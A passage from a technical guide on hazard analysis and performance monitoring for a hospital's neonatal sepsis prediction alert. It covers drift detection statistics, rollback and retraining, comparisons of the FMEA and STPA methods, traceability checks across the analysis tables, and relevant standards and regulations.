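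The ward's alert predicts infection rather than shock, so treatment doesn't prevent the outcome, but if a doctor gives antibiotics before taking blood, the test may fail to find the bacteria. Suppose the alert detects 20 of 25 infected infants, or 80%, and 5 of those 20 go undiagnosed for this reason. The records then show 15 detections among 20 infants, or 75%. A team that looked only at the number of detections would see 15 instead of 20 and raise an alarm, although the alert hadn't changed. Missing an infection that the doctors also miss makes the recorded rate too high, as happened with the ten infants recorded as healthy in the test data.

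The PHA already recommends that doctors take a blood sample before treatment, as a measure against H2. This also protects the data used for monitoring.

Feng and colleagues suggest judging the model only on patients who didn't get the extra treatment. These are mostly low-risk patients, so the model's overall error rate on them would be misleading. But the hospital can check whether patients with the same predicted risk still have the same outcomes as before. This works if treatment decisions depend only on recorded information, or if the distortion from unrecorded information stays constant over time.

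In simulations, doctors' trust in the model sometimes made drift harder to detect. When doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the drift mostly affected high-risk patients, detection took much longer because few of those patients remained untreated. When the drift affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike, trust made little difference.

One proposed way to obtain outcomes that a model has not influenced is to withhold its advice from randomly chosen patients where that is ethical. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) treats the choice between such experiments and ordinary records as part of designing the monitoring. Withholding an alert meant to prevent infant deaths would be hard to justify once doctors rely on it. A hospital could instead collect these outcomes by running the alert silently for some months before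 release.

### How soon could the ward notice?

In three months, the ward sees about 25 infants with sepsis. At a sensitivity of 80%, the alert should detect 20 of them, but the number varies by chance. If the true sensitivity is *s* and each infant is independent of the others, the chance of 16 or fewer detections is:

P(at most 16 of 25) = Σ C(25, i) × sⁱ × (1 − s)²⁵⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to 16

The probability of 16 or fewer detections in a quarter is 4.7% when *s* is 80% and 73% when *s* is 60%. A rule that raises an alarm at 16 or fewer detections therefore gives a false alarm in about 5% of quarters, but it misses a fall to 60% in about 27% of quarters. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 17%.

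The fall to 60% has a cost before anyone can detect it:

At 80%: 25 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 1.5 late treatments in three months

At 60%: 25 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 3 late treatments in three months

So the ward should expect 1.5 extra infants not treated in time during those months, and another 1.5 in the next three months if the rule fails to catch the fall. The rule takes 1.4 quarters on average to raise the alarm, and by then the expected total is about two.

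Smaller falls are more difficult to detect. At 70%, the ward would have nine late treatments a year, which is above its limit of 8. A looser rule finds more of these falls but gives more false alarms:

| Alarm at | False alarm at 80% | Catches a fall to 70% | Catches a fall to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or fewer detections | 5% | 32% | 73% |
| 17 or fewer | 11% | 49% | 85% |
| 18 or fewer | 22% | 66% | 93% |

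Pan and colleagues advise choosing a detection method according to the consequences of false alarms and of delay. Here a false alarm takes some days to investigate, while a missed fall can be fatal, which is an argument for a looser rule. The ward could also set separate warning and stop thresholds, as *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in tissue diagnosis, recommends. If the count were 18 or fewer, the model team would look for a cause. If it were 16 or fewer, the ward would change how it works without waiting for the team to find one.

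Counting late treatments directly gives a weaker signal, even though they are the hazard itself, because there are so few of them. A rule that raises an alarm at four or more late treatments in three months would give a false alarm about 6% of the time and catch the fall to 60% only 35% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the fall happens at the start of a quarter. If it happens halfway through, the rule has only about a 30% chance of catching it at the end of that quarter. Feng and colleagues use a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up the evidence after each patient to find when performance may have changed. This avoids relying on fixed quarters, but it can't make up for having few patients.

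An overall count is also poor at detecting a decline in one group. About 10 of the 25 infants weigh less than 1,000 g. If the alert's sensitivity for them fell from 65% to 45%, the quarterly count would drop by only two. Monitoring the group separately would mean judging the model on about ten infants, and such small numbers produce false alarms. In Bern, a CUSUM that compared BEACON's performance for men and women briefly crossed its warning line, which Noori and colleagues attribute to small groups of patients.

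#### Faster signals

Wards that use the same alert can combine their cases. Four such wards would have 100 infected infants in three months. Setting the alarm at 73 or fewer detections would give a false alarm about 6% of the time. If the alert got worse on all four wards, this rule would catch a fall in the detection rate to 60% more than 99% of the time. If only one ward had new monitors, the rule would catch the fall there just over a third of the time, because the unchanged results from the other three would partly hide it. Each ward therefore also needs its own count. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a similar approach in a simulation, with a separate monitor at each hospital and a severity score based on how many monitors have detected drift.

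Replaying recorded infections every night is much faster. The same recording should give the same result each time, so a single unexpected change reveals a wrong threshold or a faulty update the next morning. However, old recordings can't reveal a new strain of bacteria.

Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes another approach, used with software that looks for brain bleeds on scans. A group of additional models assesses how uncertain each prediction is and immediately gives the doctor a signal. On the ward, such a signal could identify infants whose readings lead to uncertain predictions. It would be less useful if all the models had been trained on the same old records and made the same mistake with high confidence.

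None of these signals measures sensitivity, so the ward still needs the slow count of confirmed infections.

### Fallback, rollback and retraining

Switching off a failing alert may be more dangerous than leaving it on. At a sensitivity of 60%, the ward has 12 late treatments a year. Without the alert, staff would have to notice 88% of infected infants to keep the number that low. They notice 70% of the infants the alert misses and probably a higher share of those it catches, so 88% is possible, but nobody has measured what share they would notice without the alert.

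A better fallback for H1 is to leave the alert on, tell the nurses that it is missing infections and examine every infant more often. The hospital has to decide beforehand where the extra nurses will come from. If the alert instead raises too many false alarms, which leads to H2, suspending it is easier to justify.

Rollback means restoring the previous version of the model. It works quickly when an update introduced a fault such as a wrong threshold. It doesn't help if the ward has changed, because the previous version was trained on even older patient data. It can also fail if the hospital has replaced its monitors and the old version can't process data from the new ones.

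Retraining is the usual remedy for a change in the patients or the disease, but *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause first. If readings are missing because of a loose connection, retraining would only adapt the model to the fault. Some changes also end before a retrained model is ready. For example, Noori and colleagues found that the AUROC of a New York model for predicting missed appointments fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather.

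Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining only for large, lasting ones. Recalibration adjusts the scores without changing the model. The ward could also lower its alarm threshold as a temporary fix.

A new strain of bacteria would probably justify retraining, but after three months the ward would have data on at most 25 infected infants. Some labels may also be wrong. If prompt treatment has hidden some infections, the retrained model will learn to treat correct alerts as false alarms.

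Retraining also affects monitoring. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, regular retraining delayed the alarm after a large shift by 80 patients at the median, because it partly repaired the model while evidence was still building up. After a small shift, it often repaired the model before any alarm. They advise keeping retraining data separate from monitoring data, because testing a model on cases it was trained on overstates its performance.

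Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair and compare failures before and after it to see whether it worked. On the ward, that comparison would again take months. The team should therefore test the new version before release on recent recorded infections, including enough in infants under 1,000 g, and keep the old version ready to restore.

### Changes that reopen the PHA

Evidence about a system's safety applies to the configuration the team tested. Pan and colleagues want teams to document every change to a model or its workflow and retest whatever it affects. Regulators have their own rules for changes to medical software. A retest is enough if the hazards and their severity haven't changed and the recorded assumptions still hold. Otherwise, the team has to revisit the PHA.

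| Change | Retest the model? | Reopen the PHA? |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained model with the same inputs and purpose | Yes | No, unless the test contradicts an assumption |
| A new type of monitor | Yes | Yes, because the operating conditions have changed |
| The ward starts to admit smaller infants | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |
| Fewer nurses at night | No | Yes, because staff may notice fewer of the missed infections |
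| Doctors must now act on every alert | No | Yes, because false alarms lead to H2 more often |
| An infant is harmed in a way that fits neither H1 nor H2 | Perhaps | Yes, because the list of hazards is incomplete |

Two of these changes don't affect the model, so a team that reviews only new software versions would miss them. The head nurse and the ward doctor need a way to report such changes to whoever maintains the PHA.

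Monitoring itself can lead to a change of this kind. In Bern, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors are already paying close attention. These early alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated, so the hospital stopped sending them to doctors. That was probably sensible, but a correct alarm in the first hour no longer reaches a doctor. Before doing the same, the sepsis ward would have to check that a doctor examines every infant in that hour, including at night.

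## Choosing FMEA, STPA or both: the evidence

When a change reopens the PHA, the hospital also has to decide how much further analysis to redo. A hospital that did both an FMEA and an STPA for its first alert may not want to pay for both again, and a smaller hospital may have had the staff for only one. The choice depends on what each method finds that the other misses and how long each takes. Researchers have compared the methods on both points, but only in a few small studies of conventional systems.

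### An experiment with 21 students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students in Stuttgart look for software safety requirements with FMEA, STPA and fault trees. The students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Each of three seven-person teams used every method once, on a different system each time, so a strong team or an easy system couldn't favour one method throughout.

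| Average result | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

By these shares, STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA and took 23% more time, so it produced about 10% more requirements per minute. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call STPA less efficient because they define efficiency as the time taken.

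The shares of reported requirements add up to 100%, so either no two methods led to the same requirement, which is unlikely, or duplicates were counted twice. The shares therefore show how much of the total each method produced, not what proportion of the requirements the systems needed it found. The list of requirement types also came partly from a book by Leveson, who developed STPA, so it may favor STPA.

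The times are even less certain. Each task had a two-hour limit, and the STPA teams used nearly all of it, so the experiment can't show how long they would have needed without it. Each average is also based on only three results, all from people with little experience of safety analysis. The participants rated the three methods about equally easy to use.

### Two analysts and one braking system

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already carried out an STPA, and a second carried out an FMEA without seeing the STPA results. The STPA found 22 hazards and the FMEA found 21, although many of these, such as a missing brake signal, are strictly speaking causes of hazards.

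Sulaman and colleagues report 13 hazards found by both methods, 9 found only by STPA and 8 found only by FMEA. Their list of matches gives slightly different counts. Two STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries, so the 13 shared FMEA entries correspond to only 11 STPA hazards, and the other 11 STPA hazards have no match. Of the 30 entries in the combined list, a team using only FMEA would have missed 11 and a team using only STPA would have missed 8.

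FMEA and STPA differed less in the kinds of hazard they found than STPA's supporters might expect. FMEA found many software problems, although some of those supporters had said it couldn't. STPA gave more detailed causes, such as delayed signals. Two of the hazards that only STPA found involved interactions between components, and FMEA found no hazards of that kind that STPA missed. Neither method found any human errors, which Sulaman and colleagues suggest is because people have little to do in the system. On the ward, nurses and doctors are involved in most of the ways an infant could go untreated, so this study is a poor guide to settings like the ward, where STPA should help most.

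Each method was used by only one analyst, so the effect of the method also can't be separated from the effect of the person. The FMEA analyst had worked in industry for 20 years and the STPA analyst in research for five. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) note in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* that earlier work had found low reliability for some such methods in healthcare, so two people using the same method might also have produced different lists. The analysts spent about the same time, but they estimated this only afterwards.

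Earlier comparisons had been more favourable to STPA. In one, STPA identified every cause in the fault tree for a Japanese cargo spacecraft, as well as others. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that the people who compared STPA with methods like FMEA had usually invented STPA or helped to develop it. Their results could still be right, but these researchers had more practice with STPA and probably more interest in its success.

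### Other comparisons

The radiotherapy review by Hindmarsh and colleagues includes one study, led by Pawlicki in 2016, that applied both methods to radiosurgery, a treatment that aims a high dose of radiation at a small target. FMEA gave 132 failure modes, and STPA gave 83 unsafe control actions with 472 causal scenarios. The numbers of failure modes and scenarios are not directly comparable, because a scenario is closer to a cause than to a failure mode. Eight of the failure modes had an RPN above 300, which gave the department somewhere to start, while the STPA results had no ranking.

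*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) applies the four methods to a car's automatic emergency brake. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, examines how ordinary variations in several activities can combine to cause trouble. Sun, Li and Zio judged the methods with a technology acceptance model, which considers factors such as how useful and easy to use people expect a tool to be. This can help predict whether engineers will adopt a method, but engineers can like a method that misses hazards. They also discuss combining the methods.

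Qi and colleagues rated their own method, DeepSTPA, favourably against the STPA from that study. They mostly compared the control diagrams, reasoning that a diagram with more control actions may help analysts identify more unsafe ones. A bigger diagram will usually produce a longer list of unsafe control actions, whether or not the additions matter.

*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also prefers STPA, but the alternative was functional hazard analysis, not FMEA.

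### What 30 practitioners expected

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed machine-learning systems for social and ethical risks, such as a model that works worse for some groups. Only two were engineers, and the others were mostly researchers, advisers and managers.

The interviewees already brainstormed who might be harmed, read research on similar products, tested models on different groups and with hostile inputs, and reviewed how product teams worked. Those from four of the companies described formal ethics reviews. But there was no agreed procedure or shared definition of risk. One product manager observed that sociologists tend to think about harm and engineers about failure. After release, the interviewees had no rigorous way to find problems that users, journalists or outside auditors had not reported.

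Many liked FMEA's ordered steps, and some said they already did something similar. They noticed that it doesn't prompt an analyst to consider how people interact with the model. They were also unsure how to list the functions of a large model, which are spread throughout it. One researcher said nobody could tell whether some risks were 10% or 90% likely, which would make an occurrence rating close to a guess.

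People liked that STPA starts with stakeholders and losses and shows how people and software affect each other. However, they expected it to need more training and more cooperation between teams, and they wanted evidence that it worked before trying it. Drawing the control structure could also be hard. Another researcher said it is very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system.

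The main obstacles lay mostly in how companies work rather than in either method. Companies reward product teams for launching products, so teams have little reason to welcome an analysis that causes a delay. The people who assess a system often can't change it, and it may be unclear who has to check, for instance, whether the test data are representative. One product manager thought both methods were so far from the company's engineering culture that the company would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports similar obstacles from 11 interviews, including time pressure, company culture, a lack of tools and a poor fit with modern software development.

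The interviewees knew these obstacles from their daily work, so their account of them deserves some weight. Their opinions of the methods deserve much less, because they had no expertise in safety engineering. They heard a five-minute introduction to each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed each for about ten minutes.

### The case for each method

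FMEA's main practical advantage is familiarity. Three-quarters of the 62 radiotherapy studies in the review used it and a tenth used STPA, so a hospital can find colleagues with FMEA experience and worksheets to copy. It also suits model development, which is already a series of steps. Teams can use its ratings to decide what to address first, and despite the RPN's flaws, sorting failures by severity is better than leaving them unsorted.

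STPA can produce a very long, unsorted list. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026) applied it to a radiotherapy machine that follows a tumour as the patient moves. Four physicists led the analysis with two physicists and two radiation therapists from the hospital. They identified 21 control actions and derived 108 unsafe control actions and 595 causal scenarios from them. The analysis took several online meetings, a hospital visit and a good deal of work in between.

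The hospital staff rated each of the 595 scenarios from 1 to 10 for how "interesting" it was, because there were too many to deal with at once. A scenario was interesting if no existing check covered it, if it was new or specific to the tracking system, or if it was hard to prevent. The teams took 61 scenarios further. These criteria are sensible for finding gaps, but they leave out severity, so a familiar scenario that could kill someone might rank below a new one that only delays treatment. Starting from a PHA with severity ratings would reduce that risk.

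The argument for STPA is that some of the worst problems involve no failure. In the earlier scenario, a higher alarm threshold leads nurses to trust the alert too much. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, so it is unclear what an analyst would enter as the failure mode in an FMEA.

Adding the hospital's own work to the FMEA worksheet helps, and radiotherapy departments have found many user errors that way. But the added row would probably describe the failure as a nurse not noticing a sick infant, and the natural remedy would be more training for nurses. With STPA, analysts examine what information the nurse had, which leads back to the change of threshold.

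STPA's supporters also argue that it can save effort, because an analyst can stop examining a cause after finding an effective countermeasure, whereas FMEA starts by listing every possible failure. That saving doesn't seem automatic, given the 595 scenarios. FMEA also takes considerable time, roughly 200 hours in Würzburg.

### Which method first?

For a team that builds its own model, a sensible order is the PHA, then STPA, then FMEA. The PHA gives the hazards and their severity. STPA shows which behaviours of the model could lead to those hazards, and in what circumstances. The team can then use FMEA to look for the development steps that could produce these behaviours.

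| Stage | Result on the ward |
|---|---|
| PHA | H1: an infant with sepsis is not treated in time (catastrophic) |
| STPA, unsafe control action | The alert raises no alarm for an infected infant under 1,000 g |
| STPA, loss scenarios | The model learned from too few small infants; the nurse takes the silence as a sign that the infant is well |
| FMEA | *Collect data:* the supplying hospital sends its smallest infants elsewhere. *Preprocess data:* the script discards severe cases. *Validate model:* the test has the same gap as the training data |

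Only the first loss scenario goes on to the FMEA. The second concerns the nurse, and the hospital can deal with it by telling nurses how often the alert misses small infants and by examining those infants on a schedule. The STPA keeps the FMEA worksheet short because the team only has to check whether each development step could cause one of the listed behaviours. For example, a wrong file format that delays the project by a week would not appear in the worksheet.

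The team may have to return to the STPA after the FMEA. For example, if the FMEA leads the hospital to appoint a second doctor to review doubtful diagnoses, that doctor is a new controller, who may be too busy or may rely on the same blood test as the first doctor.

Another option is to divide the system between two methods. For their mammography robot, Stefanakos and colleagues used STPA to analyse people's actions and a method called SHARD for the rest. With SHARD, analysts consider what would happen if the robot omitted a service, provided it when nobody needed it, provided it too early or too late, or used a wrong value, such as too much force. Both analyses started from the same description of the procedure.

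A hospital could similarly have data scientists do an FMEA of development while ward staff do an STPA of the alert in use. That would be faster, but each group might leave out a problem that affects both development and use. Recording ten infected infants as healthy, for example, affects both what the model learns and how far nurses trust it. The groups would have to compare results before either finished.

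FMEA can also come first, which makes sense if the team already has a worksheet for an earlier version of the model. The analysts then start the STPA with a list of ways the model can go wrong and work out which of them matter on the ward. However, they may consider only those failures and overlook cases in which the model is right.

No study has compared these orders, so the advice is based on what each method needs from the other. STPA and FMEA have also rarely been tried together on learned models. In the survey by Qi and colleagues, 17 of the 31 papers modified STPA or combined it with something else, including fault trees, but the survey's table lists no combination with FMEA.

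### When one method is enough

A small team can stop after the PHA and an FMEA if the model doesn't affect anyone's decisions in a way that could lead to a serious hazard. For example, a model might sort old patient records for an archive while staff still read the original record before every treatment. The remaining risks are mostly in the data and the software, which FMEA covers well. The team can also stop there for a retrained version of an existing alert if the PHA's assumptions still hold and an earlier STPA covers the alert's use. It then only needs to review the development steps that changed.

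The PHA and an STPA may be enough for a hospital that buys a finished alert. It can't change how the supplier labelled the data or trained the model, but it can decide who receives the alert and what they do next. The tomotherapy team likewise treated the parts the manufacturer controlled as black boxes. The hospital should still ask the supplier for its FMEA and for test results on infants like those it treats. If the supplier refuses, the hospital has to assume the gaps exist and test for them.

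A small team can carry out STPA. In *Using a systems theoretic approach to analyze safety in radiation therapy* (2020), two radiotherapy experts and a software engineer found 142 potentially unsafe control actions in an established treatment process. Working out how such actions could occur takes more effort. The tomotherapy analysis produced about 28 scenarios per control action. At that rate, a full STPA of the ward's seven control actions would produce about 200 scenarios. A small team could begin with the scenarios that lead to H1 and aren't covered by an existing check.

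If the ward builds its own alert, it has good reason to use both FMEA and STPA, because H1 can be fatal, the team controls the data, and the nurses' attention depends partly on the alert. If it can use only one, STPA is probably the better choice. The staff notice most of the infections that the alert misses, and an analysis of development alone would not protect this human backup. The data scientists could still use the published ML FMEA template as a checklist, without rating every row.

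## Checking a finished analysis, and what standards ask for

Whichever methods the hospital chooses, it ends up with several tables: a PHA, perhaps an STPA, one or two FMEA worksheets and a monitoring plan. Each can look complete even if nothing connects it to the others. Before the hospital approves the alert, someone who didn't write the tables should check the connections between them.

### Following one chain down and another up

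The reviewer picks a hazard from the PHA and traces it down to a model requirement, a data requirement, a test and a monitor. This reveals work the team never did. Then the reviewer picks a data fault from a worksheet and traces it up, through its effects on the model and the ward, to a hazard. This reveals faults the team wrote down without working out how much they matter. The reviewer should choose both starting points, because the team would naturally present its best-documented example.

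Checking two chains is quick but can easily miss a problem. If one worksheet row in ten has a broken chain, a random sample of five rows has only a 41% chance of including one, and it takes 22 rows to raise that to 90%. A reviewer with little time could trace every catastrophic hazard down to its faults, and a random sample of faults up to their hazards.

This chain for the sepsis alert is complete:

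| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H1: an infant with sepsis is not treated in time (catastrophic) |
| Limit | 8 late treatments per 100 infected infants, in each weight group |
| Unsafe control action | The alert raises no alarm for an infected infant under 1,000 g |
| Model requirement | Sensitivity of at least 73% for infants under 1,000 g, counting only alerts that leave staff enough time |
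| Data requirement | Test records of about 240 infected infants under 1,000 g, none of them used in training |
| Test result | 65%, which fails |
| Response | Nurses examine these infants more often until a new model passes |
| Monitor, once a new model passes | If the alert detects 27 or fewer of 40 such infants in a year, the ward doctor orders more frequent examinations and the model team investigates |

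The 73% minimum worked out earlier assumes that staff notice 70% of the missed cases. The ward sees only 40 infected infants of this size a year and would need six years to collect 240, so the records have to come from several hospitals. If a new model has a sensitivity of 80% for these infants, the monitor will give a false alarm in about 4% of years. If sensitivity falls back to 65%, the monitor has a 69% chance of raising the alarm within a year.

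The chain is complete even though the model fails its test, because the reviewer can see the failure, what the hospital is doing about it and who will act if it happens again.

The next chain starts from a data fault. In many of the records, the hour of onset is later than the infant's first signs.

| Link | What the team wrote | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the model | "Reduced timing accuracy" | The entry omits the direction: the model learns to alert late |
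| Hazard | Blank | A late alert can lead to H1 |
| Severity | 6 | Other rows that lead to H1 have a 9 |
| Test | The model detects 80% of infected infants in time | The team measured "in time" from the faulty hour |
| Monitor | Alerts per month | A late alert counts the same as a prompt one |
| Human backup | "Nurses will notice" | Nobody has measured how often they do |

Each entry looks reasonable by itself. But suppose that 10 of the 80 alerts come too late for staff to act on, and that staff notice the same 70% of these infants unaided. The sensitivity that matters is then 70%, and the ward has

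100 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 9

late treatments a year, one more than its limit. To repair the chain, the team has to take the hour of onset from the nurses' notes and repeat the test. Correcting only the training data would leave the old error in the measurement.

### Comparing the tables

Some gaps are easier to find by comparing the tables side by side, such as a hazard for which nobody has considered a cause in the model. In the STPA, the team noticed that a course of antibiotics could stop too soon. If the doctors made this a third hazard, the older FMEA worksheets would have no rows for it. A doctor might stop treatment because the alert has stopped, so the team has to consider whether the model can contribute to the hazard and record its answer, even if the answer is no.

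The opposite problem is a data fault with no stated effect. The entry can be "none" if someone has considered the effect, but it shouldn't be left blank. A correct "none" can become wrong when the data is put to a new use. For example, a misspelt home address doesn't affect the alert as long as nobody uses addresses to match records. If the hospital started using them to follow infants who move elsewhere, a misspelling could prevent an infant's record from being linked to a later diagnosis of sepsis.

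The reviewer should also sort the rows by hazard and compare their severities. H1 is "catastrophic" in the PHA, "major" on SCSC's scale and 9 in the process FMEA. These ratings are consistent if the team has written down how it converts one scale to another. Severities of 6 and 9 in two rows for H1 are inconsistent unless the row with the 6 can lead only to a milder form of the hazard.

Claims about human backup need the most scepticism. The reviewer can search for phrases such as "staff will notice" or "a doctor reviews" and ask who measured this, when and on which ward. Even a measurement may be weak evidence. If staff notice 14 of the 20 infections that the alert misses in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the share they notice runs from about 46% to 88%. With the present alert, staff must notice at least 60% of these infections for the ward to stay within its limit, so one year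 of records isn't enough to show that they do.

The check should also cover weaknesses in the organisation. Pan and colleagues include unclear escalation paths and weak change control among the conditions that determine whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure. For example, a monitor with a well-chosen threshold still fails if its alerts go to a doctor who left the hospital last year.

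### Which standards name a method

None of the documents in this table requires FMEA or STPA. They differ in how clearly they call for linking data to harm.

| Document | Applies to | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Data requirements that trace to safety requirements on the AI |
| ISO 21448 | Vehicle functions that work as designed but may not be good enough | A search for weaknesses in the function and the conditions that expose them |
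| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions, in any industry | Guidance only |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | A safety case, with indicators tied to its claims |
| ISO 14971 | Medical devices | Each hazard traced to its risk controls and their verification |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | AI-enabled medical devices in the US | A risk assessment and a test plan for each planned change |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 10 | High-risk AI systems | An acceptable remaining risk for each hazard, and a search for data gaps |

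Some older standards do name methods. The American military standard describes the PHA as a separate task that a contract can require. The civil aviation guideline ARP4761A describes functional hazard assessment, fault trees and FMEA, though for conventional systems.

### Cars: an explicit link from data to safety

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), contains the clearest requirement for a link, but its scope excludes hazard analysis, which it leaves to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards. It includes an STPA example, but only in an informative annex, which contains no requirements. A carmaker could therefore follow the document correctly while starting from a safety requirement that rests on a poor hazard analysis. AMLAS has the same limitation.

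From that point on, the developer must follow strict rules, which Hawkins (2025) summarises for the British standards body BSI in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The developer must analyse each data set for insufficiencies, their root causes and whether they could violate a safety requirement on the AI. The data requirements must address those insufficiencies and trace back to the safety requirements. The developer must also report any part of the input space where the AI doesn't meet its requirements to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. On the ward, that would mean telling the nurses and doctors about the 65%.

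Hawkins illustrates this with the stop-sign detector that he and Paterson also used to explain AMLAS, and carries the chain on to the data. He sets five data requirements:

- The images resemble those from the vehicle's own camera.
- They show only signs found on UK roads.
- Each labelled box contains the whole sign, even if something partly hides it.
- Every type of sign defined in the British regulations has the same number of samples.
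- The samples cover each viable combination of weather, light, damage and obstruction.

The data are about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes.

Tracing these requirements in both directions raises several questions. The developers removed signs that don't exist in Britain, but this doesn't add the British signs missing from the German data. To equalise the classes, they merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded some of the many speed-limit signs. The merger is probably harmless, since a driver should slow down for any large animal. Discarding speed-limit signs is harder to justify, because confusing two speed limits can kill someone. Equal class sizes are convenient for training, but the hazard of a missed stop sign doesn't require them.

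The last requirement is also more demanding than it looks. Hawkins lists six conditions with three or four levels each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Covering each combination once for each of the 43 classes would take 74,304 images, more than the whole data set contains. Some combinations aren't viable, and the developers added synthetic images where there were too few of heavy rain. A reviewer would still want a list of the combinations that remain uncovered.

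The test is stronger because people who did not develop the model create the test data and add cases that experts consider difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The selected model keeps its required score up to a haze setting of 0.5. A reviewer would need to know how much real fog that represents, because the requirement includes "high" fog. Gaps like these are no reason to reject the approach, since the use case is a short illustration that doesn't cover everything in the standard, and they are easy to find because the chain is written down.

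ISO/IEC TR 5469 helps earlier, when a team decides how much of this work a function needs. It sorts functions by what the AI is used for and by how well existing standards can show that the technology is safe. ISO notes that the ordinary standard may be enough for the simplest class.

UL 4600 ties each indicator to a claim in the safety case, so a reviewer can check the link in the opposite direction, starting from a monitor and asking which claim it would disprove. In the broken chain, "alerts per month" would not disprove any claim.

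### Medical devices: an old standard with new guidance

ISO 14971 has long required manufacturers to keep a risk management file in which they can trace each hazard to its analysis, the controls and the remaining risk. Its general companion, ISO/TR 24971, describes PHA, FMEA and fault trees as options. ISO 14971 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and uses "hazardous situation" for the circumstances in which people are exposed to it. H1 is closer to a hazardous situation, so a reviewer who looked only in the "hazard" column might wrongly conclude that the manufacturer had left it out.

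In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. BSI's *Medical devices — Guidance on the application of ISO 14971* says the guidance covers training data, bias, drift, retraining and monitoring after release. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) points out that it adds no new process or requirements. It doesn't prescribe a method, and manufacturers with a working ISO 14971 process can keep it.

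The final draft, which ISO (2025) put to a vote the previous August, had annexes with examples of hazards and hazardous situations. Its American forerunner, AAMI TIR34971, also has tables of these, along with harms and possible controls, according to GlobalSpec's *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023). These tables can help a team find hazards it has overlooked, but like any general list, they can't supply the severity of a harm.

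The draft also stressed that a manufacturer should set acceptance criteria while developing the concept, before training the model. A limit chosen after the test can always be set so that the model meets it. A reviewer should therefore check that the PHA is dated before the sensitivity requirement, and the requirement before the test report.

The published guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, but not the use of a language model to work on the risk file. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes a language-model framework for medical device safety documents.

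The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan for changes after release. Under its final guidance, first issued in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. For the ward's alert, a plan might cover retraining on newer records with the same inputs. The reviewer should check that the protocol includes a separate test on infants under 1,000 g. A change that reopens the PHA, such as requiring doctors to act on every alert, is unlikely to fit such a plan.

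### The EU AI Act and aviation

The EU AI Act sets general rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the risk management rules, as amended up to July 2026. It requires providers to judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. They must test the system against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds, and use monitoring data to look for further risks. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, a group that includes every patient on the ward.

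The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine how they collected and labelled their data, state their assumptions about what the data measure, and identify gaps that prevent compliance with the law. The data must be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

Neither article explicitly requires a provider to trace a data gap to a hazard, but the link follows indirectly. If a lack of small infants in the data makes the remaining risk of H1 unacceptable, the gap prevents compliance with Article 9, so the provider has to find it under Article 10. A provider could still write two separate documents without cross-references, and the two-way check would catch this.

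These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as AI in employment and education;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, which include medical devices, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms.

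A high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date generally has to comply with the rules only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Whether retraining counts as a significant change could therefore matter a great deal to a hospital with an older alert.

Article 9 of the AI Act lets medical device manufacturers combine the risk management it requires with the process they already follow under other EU law, so they may not have to do all the work twice. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where it can limit the Act's requirements because a sector already has equivalent rules, and publish guidelines on avoiding duplication.

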